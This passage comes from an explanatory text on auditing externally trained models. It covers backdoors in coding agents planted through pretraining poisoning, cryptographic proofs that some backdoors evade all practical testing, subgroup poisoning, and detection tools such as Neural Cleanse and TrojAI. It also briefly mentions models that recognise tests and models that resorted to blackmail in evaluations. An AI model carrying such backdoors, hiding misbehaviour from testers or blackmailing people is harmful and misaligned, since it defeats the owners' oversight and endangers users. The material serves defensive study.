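Backdoors can do more damage in agents, language models that take actions such as running commands on a computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch. They poisoned a small part of the text for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, then turned the models into agents using only clean data. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run an attacker's command when the trigger appeared.

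With the more effective of the two types of trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts containing the trigger. The middle model did so on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. None of the agents ever produced the command on an ordinary set of command-line tasks.

This trigger was text that might occur naturally on one particular organisation's computers. A public benchmark would be unlikely to contain it, but the organisation might set off the backdoor by testing the agent on copies of its own files. Testing in realistic conditions therefore offers some protection against triggers that would appear in real use, but none against a trigger that the attacker sends later.

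In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in existing models with 4 and 9 billion parameters by training them further. When the trigger was present, the backdoors succeeded up to 96.2% of the time. The table compares ordinary test scores from the two studies, using the final version of each backdoored model.

| Study and model size | Ordinary test | Without backdoor | With backdoor |
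|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion | General benchmarks, after pretraining | 58.3% | 58.5% |
| | First word of a command correct | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| | Whole command correct | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| Syros and colleagues, 4 billion | Tasks in a computer terminal | 31.0% | 35.6% |
| | Repairs to real software | 42.9% | 40.9% |
| Syros and colleagues, 9 billion | Tasks in a computer terminal | 40.9% | 36.5% |
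| | Repairs to real software | 54.3% | 47.3% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that testing ability on clean inputs shows no sign of the backdoor, and their scores support this. But the larger model in *Kerkoporta* scored 7 points lower on software repairs over 500 tasks, which is about 2.2 standard errors if the two runs are independent. Someone who compared it with the original model could notice the drop.

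That person would still have trouble finding the reason. Much of the loss came from tasks on which the model ran out of time. On the other tasks, the scores were 59.2% and 57.9%. Syros and colleagues also cite earlier work in which harmless fine-tuning lowered small coding models' scores by about five points, so a lower score alone isn't evidence of a backdoor.

Anyone who downloads a finished model also faces this danger. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved versions of a model) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta*. Someone who downloads a checkpoint depends on its maker as much as Ana depends on her cloud provider, but usually has no contract with that maker.

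### Why better tests may not help

Cleverer tests might have found the trigger in these experiments. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some backdoors, no practical set of tests could. In their bank example, Snoogle could secretly sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells applicants how to change a few minor digits in their applications so that the model always approves the loan.

Their first proof uses digital signatures, which people normally use to show that a message is genuine. The signer makes signatures with a secret key, and anyone can check them with a public key. Without the secret key, producing a valid signature is infeasible, even for someone who has seen many others.

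The backdoored model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the original model. The two models can therefore differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester with a fast method for finding such an input could use it to forge signatures without the secret key, which is assumed to be infeasible.

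If one string in 2¹²⁸ is a valid signature, an owner who ran a billion random tests a second for a billion years would have less than one chance in ten trillion of finding one. The proof also covers tests the owner chooses cleverly, including tests that depend on earlier answers. It rules out every method that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

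The result applies to any classifier, provided one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a standard candidate, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Mathematicians have not proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography would fail if they didn't.

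This protection works for an attacker when the victim can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who inspects the weights. Such a person might discover that the model contains a backdoor but still be unable to find an input that sets it off.

### Backdoors hidden from someone who sees the weights

In the second proof, the tester has the finished model, including its weights, and the training data. The proof covers a narrower class of models, those with one hidden layer of units based on the cosine function. The program draws that layer's weights at random, and training adjusts only the final layer, which combines the units' outputs into an answer.

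The attacker runs the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and changes only the random draws. The altered weights follow a hidden pattern that looks random to anyone without the key. When the attacker adds the key to an input, the output of every cosine unit changes sign, and so does the model's answer.

To detect the pattern, a tester would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. The tester receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. In the honest case, z is a random number between 0 and 1. In the tampered case,

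z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1)

Here s is a secret direction, ⟨y, s⟩ measures how far y points in that direction, γ is a scale factor, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" keeps only the part after the decimal point. The tester has to decide which case produced the pairs. Earlier researchers showed that this is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A typical one is to find an approximately shortest step from one grid point to another.

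Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar proof for networks of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. The proof relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, the problem of finding an unusual pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

| Backdoor | What the tester can use | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Inputs and answers | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
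| Hidden pattern in cosine units | Weights and training data | One hidden layer with random, fixed weights | Worst-case lattice problems are hard |
| Hidden pattern in ReLU units | Weights and training data | One hidden layer with random, fixed weights | Sparse principal component analysis is hard |

Ana's image filter would normally have many layers, and training would adjust all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor hidden in the starting weights could survive this, and called their construction a proof of concept. With this construction, anyone who sees one input both with and without the trigger can work out the key by subtraction and use it on other inputs. The signature backdoor doesn't have this weakness.

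The proofs do not show that the backdoors in the experiments above are undetectable. Most of those experiments planted the backdoor through poisoned data, and Goldwasser and colleagues think such backdoors probably leave detectable traces. Some tools search a model's weights for signs of tampering. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can identify anomalous edits.

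Finding an input that makes a model err doesn't prove sabotage. Networks that no one has tampered with also make mistakes on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a backdoor can work with a much smaller change to the input than adversarial examples require in a network without one, and that only someone with the key can use the version based on digital signatures.

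### The lattice results of November 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic announced a faster quantum algorithm for some lattice problems, which raises the question of whether the proof for cosine units still holds. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, distinguishes generic lattices from structured ones, which have special algebraic properties that make cryptography more efficient. The new algorithm exploits that structure.

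The proof for cosine units assumes that problems on arbitrary, unstructured lattices are hard. CIRG, a group of cryptographers, reports in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic found no better attack on cryptography based on unstructured lattices, with either quantum or ordinary computers. Other results from the same work strengthened the theoretical case for this cryptography. CIRG does not discuss backdoors, but its account implies that Anthropic's algorithm does not undermine the proof's assumption.

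Even on structured lattices, the new attack is far from practical. CIRG estimates that breaking the smallest versions of the current US standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Ryan explains that the advantage appears only for lattices much larger than those in use.

Related research on the "dihedral coset problem" could matter more. Regev showed two decades ago that a good enough quantum algorithm for this problem would solve certain problems on lattices without special structure. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) gives a fast algorithm for a version in which a number called the modulus has only small prime factors. This algorithm would threaten the proof only if someone could convert problems on arbitrary lattices into that version, in a form the algorithm can handle.

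The signature proof doesn't depend on lattices. Some signature schemes do, but an attacker could choose one that doesn't. CIRG also mentions slightly faster attacks on structured lattices that follow from OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. That refutation doesn't rule out one-way functions, because the new method for solving those problems isn't known to run in polynomial time.

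### Disarming a backdoor without finding it

An owner may be able to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether one exists. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a method called smoothing, in which the owner runs the model on several copies of each input, each with small random changes, and averages the answers. If Snoogle's trigger is an exact combination of minor digits in a loan application, random changes to those digits will usually break the combination.

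Smoothing works only when the random noise it adds is much larger than the attacker's change, but more noise makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. An attacker who knows how much noise the owner will add can design a trigger that still works, perhaps one so large that the noise needed to remove it would ruin the model's accuracy.

The owner could also train the delivered model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this can fail completely, by showing how to convert any network into one that gives the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent. The conversion adds a layer, which an owner who specified the layout might notice. In *BadNets*, the backdoor survived retraining even without this conversion.

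*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that an owner can sometimes remove the effect of a backdoor using only the model's answers. A simple case is when the correct answers follow a linear rule, so that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). To get the answer for an input x, the owner picks a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If the numbers wrap around as on a clock, each of these inputs looks completely random on its own, so neither is likely to contain the trigger, even if x does. The owner can repeat this with new values of r and take the most common result.

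This defence relies on known mathematical structure in the correct answers, which the attacker cannot change. The paper covers linear and polynomial rules and one broader class of functions. Nobody knows such a rule for whether a photograph is inappropriate, so Ana couldn't use the method on her filter.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask when an owner can detect a trigger as it arrives. They describe a game in which an attacker changes a function's output on one input and leaves it the same almost everywhere else. The defender then sees the function and an input, and must judge whether the input is the trigger. The attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger, which gives the defender a chance they do not have in Goldwasser and colleagues' set-up.

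If computing power is unlimited, the defender's chances depend mainly on how flexible the class of functions is. A defender with realistic computing power can succeed for every class that a program can learn efficiently from examples. Defence is easier than learning for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions.

The defender has no efficient method for general computer programs of reasonable size if indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of program scrambling, is possible. Large neural networks can represent very complicated functions, so they may be closer to these programs than to decision trees. But the result concerns the functions that are hardest to defend, and the networks that ordinary training produces may be easier.

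### Models that recognise a test

Even without an attacker, a language model may behave differently in tests if it can distinguish them from real use. Good behaviour in tests would then be weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use, and more tests of the same kind would not help if the model recognised those too. Testers would need inputs that the model can't distinguish from real ones.

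## Tests that look class by class and group by group

Testing on ordinary data can't reveal a backdoor whose trigger is missing from that data, but it can reveal the kind of damage done to Ana's filter. To find that damage, the owner has to compare the model's results for each class and group with those of a model trained without sabotage.

### Ana's filter, cell by cell

Suppose Ana's filter has three classes, "benign", "violent" and "sexual", and the site blocks images labeled "violent" or "sexual". Its confusion matrix has six cells for errors, and some errors do more harm than others. If the filter labels a violent image "sexual", the site still blocks it. If it labels a benign image "violent", the error annoys a user. Ana should track how many violent and sexual images the filter labels "benign", because those reach the site.

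To judge the number of such misses, Ana needs enough images and a standard of comparison. Her original test set had only 100 inappropriate images, so suppose she collects 1,000. She also pays a second provider for five reference runs, which miss 290, 296, 301, 303 and 312 of the 1,000 images (invented numbers). The average is about 300 and the standard deviation about 8. With five reference runs, a result counts as abnormal if it is more than about 2.3 standard deviations from the average, so Ana accepts at most 319 misses.

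An honest run can stay within that limit and still produce a filter that isn't good enough. If 1% of a million daily uploads are inappropriate, a filter that misses 30% of them lets through 3,000 a day. If the site can handle only 2,000, Ana needs a second, stricter limit that even the reference models would fail.

She should set both limits before delivery, because a poor score is tempting to excuse once the model has arrived and the launch date is close. A limit agreed in advance can also go into the contract.

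A classifier with many classes has too many cells in its confusion matrix to check one by one. The matrix for CIFAR-100 has 9,900 cells for errors, and the honest model in the dropout study made about 3,900 errors, an average of 0.4 per cell. Row and column totals are more useful. A row shows low recall when the model often fails to recognise that class, and a column total is high when the model overuses that label, as happened with "apple" in that study. Single cells are worth checking only for particular mistakes that would be very harmful, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit.

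### Groups the labels leave out

Class-by-class tests can miss a failure that affects only part of a class. For example, a filter could catch most violent photographs but miss nearly all violent drawings, and its recall for "violent" would still look good if the test set had few drawings.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues found such gaps in models that read X-rays (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, 2019). They use "hidden stratification" for groups within a class that the labels don't record. The table gives some results as AUC, the chance that the model scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

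| X-rays | Condition | Overall result | Weak group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelvis, Royal Adelaide Hospital | Hip fracture | Recall 98.1% | Subtle fractures: 90.0% |
| Limbs, MURA dataset | Any abnormality | AUC 0.91 | Degenerative joint disease: 0.76 |
| Chest, CXR14 dataset | Collapsed lung | AUC 0.87 | Patients without a chest drain: 0.77 |

The chest result is the most worrying because the model did worst on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis. A chest drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had one. The AUC for those cases was 0.94, which suggests that the model had partly learned to recognise the treatment.

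The other two results need more caution. Only 38 of the 643 hip fractures were subtle, so the Wilson interval for recall on them runs from about 76% to 96%. In MURA, the dataset's labels marked only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease as abnormal, so the model learned from many mislabeled examples. An owner who breaks down a score by group also needs the labels to be right within each group.

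Nobody had sabotaged these models. The weaknesses came from the data, so honest reference runs on the same data would probably share them, and a comparison with those runs would find nothing unusual. But Ana's second limit, which is based on what the site can tolerate, would catch the weaknesses.

For the pelvis and limb X-rays, a radiologist labelled the groups within the class. The problem with chest drains was found by a radiologist who looked through the model's errors and noticed how many of the missed cases had no drain. An owner can use either method without access to the training process, but labelling groups depends on thinking of the right ones, and reviewing errors depends on seeing what they have in common.

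### Poisoning aimed at one group

An attacker can deliberately make a model perform badly on one group. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) did this by adding mislabelled examples of the group to the model's training data. They defined groups either by recorded attributes, such as education, race and gender, or by using a program to find clusters of similar examples. The attack needs no trigger, because the model fails on ordinary members of the group.

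The table shows results for clusters. For each dataset, it gives the average for the five groups that suffered most.

| Data | Accuracy before the attack | Points lost within the group | Points lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 86.3% | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| Faces (gender) | 96.3% | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| Census records (income) | 83.7% | 34.3 | 1.4 |
| Film reviews (positive or negative) | 91.3% | 12.9 | 0.5 |

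If a group makes up a share s of the test data, then

overall accuracy lost = s × (loss within the group) + (1 − s) × (loss elsewhere)

The researchers divided the data into 100 clusters, so a typical group makes up about 1% of it. At that size, the ruined group in CIFAR-10 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.6 points, and the slight damage elsewhere lowers it by another 1.3. An owner with several reference runs might notice the total loss of 1.9 points, but the model would only seem slightly worse, and the overall score would not reveal the ruined group.

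These are the most successful attacks among many, so an attacker targeting a particular group could do much less damage. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) confirms that groups in the census data differ widely in how vulnerable they are, even to stronger attacks. These attacks work by adding examples, but an outside trainer can also interfere with training in other ways.

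Testing accuracy on the targeted group would expose this kind of attack if the owner had enough data on that group. In one case, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. Detecting a drop of that size in a single comparison takes about 100 group members for each model. The census groups that Jagielski and colleagues defined by recorded attributes had only 10 to 100 members in the data, so an owner would often have to collect more.

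They also proved that an attacker can defeat any training method that labels each group using only that group's examples. If the attacker adds as many mislabelled examples of a group as there are genuine ones, the method can't distinguish the two. With n training examples in k groups, the smallest group has at most n/k examples, so adding that many mislabelled ones is enough to make the method fail more than half the time. The attack can therefore be smaller when the data is more varied.

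The proof covers simple methods such as nearest neighbours, which gives each input the label of the most similar training examples. It is less certain whether the proof applies to neural networks, and in the experiments no group's accuracy fell to zero. The proof also assumes a fully automatic defence. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that people could get around the proof's limits with a varied, carefully labelled validation set, provided they know which groups an attacker might choose.

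### Worst-group accuracy

An owner who has labelled the groups can summarise the results by the lowest score:

worst-group accuracy = the smallest of the accuracies for the separate groups

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, use a standard example called Waterbirds, in which a model has to tell landbirds from waterbirds. Most landbirds in the training data appear against land and most waterbirds against water, so the model may learn to judge by the background. These test results are invented:

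| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Landbirds on water | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Waterbirds on water | 450 | 432 | 96% |
| Waterbirds on land | 50 | 30 | 60% |

Overall accuracy is 94.3%, and recall is 96.2% for landbirds and 92.4% for waterbirds. An owner who checked every class would see nothing wrong, even though accuracy on the worst group is 60%.

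The lowest of many group scores is low partly by chance. Suppose a test covers 20 groups of 25 images each, and the model's true accuracy is 90% on every group. The worst group will still score about 78% on average. The owner should compare the delivered model's worst-group accuracy with that of reference models on the same images, since chance lowers their scores too.

Developers can also train a model to do well on this measure. GroupDRO, the standard method, focuses training on whichever group the model currently handles worst. But *Beyond Metadata*, a 2026 paper on medical imaging, points out that such methods assume someone has already identified the groups, and that the records needed to do so are often incomplete.

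### Searching for weak groups

When nobody has recorded the groups, a program can look for them. A neural network computes a list of numbers for each test image, with similar images getting similar numbers. The program uses these numbers to sort the images into clusters, then ranks the clusters by how often the model gets them wrong. A person looks at the worst clusters and tries to work out what the images in each have in common. Some programs also suggest a description, as Domino does by comparing each cluster with a list of phrases (*CASPER*, 2026).

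Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a basic version of this clustering. It worked well on the chest X-rays, where 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had a chest drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On MURA, the two clusters contained almost the same mix of conditions.

In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) compared four programs on models with known weak groups. They created each weakness by mislabelling the group's training images, much as Jagielski and colleagues did, so their results are a fair guide to whether an owner could find a poisoned group. A false discovery is a reported cluster that matches none of the planted weaknesses.

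| Program | Weak groups found, artificial images | False discoveries, artificial images | Weak groups found, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

On real photographs, even the best program found fewer than half of the weak groups, although the researchers used a looser standard for a match. They couldn't measure false discoveries there, because a model trained on real photographs may also have weaknesses that nobody planted. The programs also did worse when a model had several weak groups, and most did worse when a group was narrowly defined.

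It is hard to say which program is best. PlaneSpot came first in a comparison by Plumb and colleagues, who developed it. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) tested four programs in 886 settings, and its own method came first while PlaneSpot usually came last. Konforti and colleagues measured what share of the ten most typical images in the best-matching cluster belonged to a known weak group. On ordinary networks, Domino averaged 44% to 75% across four datasets and Spotlight 0% to 25%. Their own method reached 78% to 100%, but it works only on models that first predict named features, such as a bird's size, and then use them to choose a class. *HiBug2* (2025), which presents another method, says the field has no standard evaluation.

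Clustering can also fail because a model's own numbers may leave out the feature that explains its errors. Networks learn to ignore differences that don't help with their task, such as small changes in how a scanner recorded an image. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) calls this a paradox. An owner who suspects the trainer has a second problem, because the model's numbers come from the suspected training run. Domino avoids this second problem by using numbers from a separate, publicly available network.

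A cluster of errors doesn't prove that a model fails on a whole group of images. Plumb and colleagues describe a model that correctly labels 90% of images of zebras with people. A program that collects the other 10% would make it seem that the model fails on all such images. To check, the owner has to guess what the collected images share, gather new images that fit the guess, and measure accuracy on those. These guesses are often wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), users could describe what most images in a cluster had in common, but the model didn't necessarily do badly on other images that fitted the description. Different users also drew different conclusions from the same cluster.

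### False alarms and small groups

If an owner has recorded attributes for each example, such as the writer's age or the type of camera, a program can search those attributes directly. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) compared programs of this kind on simulated essay scores. In some simulations, the scoring model treated everyone alike. In others, its average error differed by 0.3 points between two equal groups, on a scale from 1 to 4. Each cell shows how often the program raised an alarm when there was no difference, then how often it did when there was one.

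| Program | 100 essays | 500 essays | 1,000 essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairTree, fluctuation test | 2%, 41% | 3%, 100% | 5%, 100% |
| FairTree, permutation test | 4%, 7% | 4%, 35% | 3%, 73% |
| SliceLine, sensitive setting | 94%, 95% | 26%, 66% | 3%, 66% |

With 100 essays, SliceLine raised an alarm almost every time, whether or not anything was wrong. At its default setting it never raised one, even with 1,000 essays. The owner would have to know the size of the problem in advance to choose a good setting. The better version of FairTree, Debelak's own program, avoided both faults. But it found the problem in only 32% of simulations when the weak group was 50 essays out of 500 and the difference was slightly smaller, compared with 91% when the weak group had 100 essays.

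An owner can reduce false alarms by repeating only the suspicious comparisons on new data. Suppose 200 checks at the 5% level produce ten false alarms. If the owner retests those ten on fresh examples at the same level, about one false alarm will remain in every two audits. Retesting also misses more real problems. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, both will detect it only 64% of the time.

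Rare groups are harder to test because the data may not exist. The owner can search for examples, as Ana did with inappropriate images, or stage new ones. If neither is possible, the owner still knows which inputs the test didn't cover and can send those to a human reviewer.

Any search still requires guessing which groups matter. An owner can narrow the guess by asking which failures would do the most harm and who would gain from them. For example, someone may want to get a certain kind of banned image past an image filter, so the owner should score the filter separately on each banned kind. Checking a random sample of real decisions is a useful backup because it requires no guess.

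### What replaces classes in a language model

A language model that writes free text has no fixed classes, so the owner has to choose other categories, such as topic, language, task or type of user. *BehaviorBox* (2025) observes that it is often hard to know in advance which categories matter for performance.

Testing every combination of categories takes many questions. A company with a customer-service model might test ten topics in eight languages. At 100 questions for each combination, that takes 8,000 questions, and 100 are still too few to detect a moderate drop. The overall scores for each topic and language are based on more questions, but they can hide a failure in one combination. If accuracy falls by 40 points on refunds in Polish and nowhere else, the score for refunds falls by 5 points and the score for Polish by 4.

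In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) grouped questions by how many lookups they required. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to find codes in documents full of linked tables, and it answered 102 of 160 questions correctly. Its error rate was 7.5% when getting from a project to its code took one lookup and 65% when it took three. In several of the wrong answers, the model gave an intermediate result instead of the final code.

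To avoid false alarms, Repantis and colleagues search for patterns in one half of the questions and check them in the other. In the first half, they compare each gap in error rates with the gaps that appear when they shuffle the group labels at random. They report a gap only if it is unusually large compared with the shuffled ones and is still at least ten percentage points in the second half. In simulated audits with no real patterns, using the first half alone produced a false finding in 10% to 23% of cases. Adding the second-half check reduced this to between 3% and 9%. A standard statistical correction followed by the same check produced a false finding in about 1.5% of cases.

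The method found nothing on two public benchmarks of 150 and 115 questions, although SliceLine picked out groups with error rates of up to 93%. One gap on the smaller benchmark shrank from 36 points in the first half to 5 in the second. But samples this small can't rule out real problems. In simulations, the method confirmed a real gap of 15 points less than 10% of the time, and the gap had to be at least 36 points for the method to confirm it about 80% of the time.

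### Behavioural tests and altered inputs

Testers can write new examples to check a particular behaviour instead of sorting existing ones into groups. Repantis and colleagues mention CheckList, which organises such tests for language software, and AdaTest, which helps testers add more. The simplest tests have an obvious right answer. For example, a program that detects negative reviews should flag "I hated this film". A model that fails many of these tests has a problem, even if its average score is high.

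Other tests check whether altering an input changes the output. A filter should give a photograph the same label after Ana mirrors it or darkens it slightly. She doesn't need to know the correct label, so she can run this test on thousands of unlabelled uploads and count how often the label changes. She can also make a change that should affect the output. If she pastes a violent photograph into a harmless collage, the filter should become more likely to block the collage.

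Altering a model's inputs can reveal what it relies on. Plumb and colleagues cite earlier studies in which skin cancer models relied partly on the ink marks that dermatologists draw around lesions. A tester could edit out the marks and see whether the diagnosis changes. The edit itself might confuse the model, so the tester should make a similar edit elsewhere in the image as a control.

These tests reveal a problem only if the tester thinks to check for it. Mirroring would probably not have exposed the sabotage of Ana's filter, because a filter biased towards "benign" is biased the same way on both versions of an image. Testing the filter on clearly inappropriate images would have had a better chance of exposing it.

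### Keeping the test from the trainer

All these tests work better if the outside trainer doesn't know them and can't fit the model to them. Ana therefore has to be careful what she tells the trainer after a test. If she rejects a model and sends back the images it got wrong, she can't use those images to test the next version.

Hiding the individual examples may not be enough if the trainer knows what kind of test to expect. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with no bad intent, in which Anthropic tried to correct misbehaviour in its own models. The tests gave the model a strong goal and a chance to pursue it unethically, for example through blackmail. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on similar but separate scenarios. Examples of good behaviour alone reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its values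 reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%.

Training a model on scenarios like those in a test did not reduce its misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to prevent it. A much smaller and different set of examples, in which the model advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, improved the test score just as much and gave better results on a broader assessment. So even when the trainer is honest, a good score after training on cases similar to the test is weak evidence of how the model will behave in other situations.

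An honest trainer still needs to know what the owner wants, so Ana can state in the contract that the filter must catch at least 80% of inappropriate images. She can keep secret the test images, the list of groups she will score separately and the ways she will alter the inputs, and change some of these for each delivery.

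## Examining the trained model's weights and activations

Besides testing a delivered model, an owner can examine its weights and activations. The weights are fixed numbers that the owner can read directly. The activations are the outputs of the model's units, which the owner can record while the model processes an input. Researchers have built many tools that search these numbers for signs of tampering, and nearly all of them look for backdoors. Researchers score these tools on models they have trained or altered themselves, so they know which ones a tool should flag.

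### Reconstructing a trigger

Suppose Ana suspects that some small sticker makes her filter label any image "benign". She doesn't know what the sticker looks like, but a program can search for one. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method on which many later ones build, takes a set of ordinary images and a class t, and looks for a single patch that makes the model assign all of them to t. It adjusts the patch in small steps to reduce

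average error (patched images, with t as the desired label) + λ × (size of the patch)

This search works like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the patch changes. The number λ sets the penalty for large patches. The program repeats the search for every class and compares the patch sizes. If nine classes need patches of about 100 pixels and the tenth needs only 12 (invented numbers), the tenth is probably the target of a backdoor.

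The search can be very slow. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US research programme on backdoors, describes this problem for object detectors, which locate and label several things in one picture. Existing tools needed about 50 hours per model, but the programme allowed ten minutes. A newer tool, ODSCAN, starts with the most likely combinations of object and class and finishes in a few hundred seconds.

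Patches can also change how a model classifies images when nobody has tampered with it. A patch that looks like antlers may make the model classify many horses as deer, because antlers are a real difference between the two. A program called Ex-Ray finds the internal features that separate two classes in ordinary images, and doesn't count a patch as a sign of tampering if it changes mostly the same features. Ex-Ray raised the accuracy of one earlier scanner by between 17% and 41%.

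Words are harder to search than pixels because a program can't change a word slightly. PICCOLO, a program for text classifiers, instead gives each vocabulary word a probability of belonging to the trigger and adjusts those probabilities. BAIT, a program for language models, searches for the hidden output. It tries each word or word fragment as a possible beginning and checks whether the model then completes one particular text with unusual confidence, whatever ordinary prompt came before. This suits backdoors that always produce the same text, because training on a fixed text makes each word strongly predict the next.

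Triggers based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028", are even harder to find. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from a known bad action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Learning what tampered weights look like

Researchers can also train many models of the same kind, some clean and some tampered with. They reduce each model's weights to summary figures, such as the largest, smallest and average weight in each layer, and train an ordinary classifier on these figures to tell the two groups apart. Then they apply the classifier to the suspect model.

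The summary figures should not depend on the order of the units, because swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the table of weights but not the network's outputs. Averages and maximums don't depend on the order, and neither do singular values, which measure how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions.

A simpler test uses only the weights of the final layer. If a trigger makes the model assign every kind of image to one class, a much wider range of features has to count toward that class than toward the others. In many networks, the weights leading to that class then have an unusually large sum, which a standard outlier test can detect.

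Weight classifiers are usually fast and need no images. But they give only a probability of tampering, whereas the owner can try out a reconstructed trigger on new images. The classifiers also need hundreds of clean and tampered example models, which an owner who has paid for one image filter doesn't have.

### The TrojAI trials

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop ways to detect backdoors in models that someone else trained. The organisers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. In the early image rounds, they made training pictures by pasting traffic signs onto street scenes. To create a backdoor, they added coloured shapes to some of the pictures and changed their labels.

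For each round, the organisers published some labelled models so research teams could build detectors. They kept the test models secret on computers at NIST, the US standards agency. The teams submitted programs, which NIST ran offline, so nobody could inspect the test models by hand.

The main score was AUC, which here is the chance that a detector scores a random tampered model higher than a random clean one. The table shows the best result for trigger reconstruction and the result for one team's weight classifier, where Reese and colleagues report them.

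| Round | Trigger reconstruction | Weight classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.93 | |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Malware in Android apps, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | |

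A detector with an AUC of 0.93 can still miss many tampered models. If the scores of clean and tampered models follow bell curves of equal width, it catches about 67% of tampered models when the owner accepts false alarms on 5% of clean ones, and about 40% when the owner accepts false alarms on only 1%.

The perfect score for language models comes from a test of 12 models. If half of them were tampered with, a detector that guessed would rank them perfectly once in 924 tries, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But a detector that misses 39% of tampered models would still catch all six about 5% of the time. The backdoors were also unusually easy to find. A model that had learned the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase when given only "mercury". BAIT did nearly as well in a larger test of 125 language models, with an average AUC of 0.98, but most of those backdoors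 also produced a fixed text.

Backdoors became harder to detect from a model's weights as models grew larger. A large network has many spare weights, so a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes instead of a few obvious ones.

### Detectors on models they were not built for

An owner's model will rarely match the ones used to build a detector. The TrojAI organisers tested how much this matters by taking detectors from three image rounds held between August 2020 and February 2021 and running each on the models from the other two. All three rounds set the same task and differed only in details such as the triggers and training methods. The best detectors from the first of these rounds did a little better than guessing on the second round's models, and those from one of the two leading teams did poorly on the third round's. One team's later detectors did well on the newest models and one earlier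 set, and reasonably well on the other earlier set. Another leading team's later detectors worked mainly on models from the round they were built for.

Transfer worked better for programs that learn to move through a simple game world. Untampered programs react strongly to signs of danger, such as lava ahead, but tampered ones may not. A detector that measured these reactions had an AUC of 0.99 in one world and 0.98 in a randomised version, without any adjustment.

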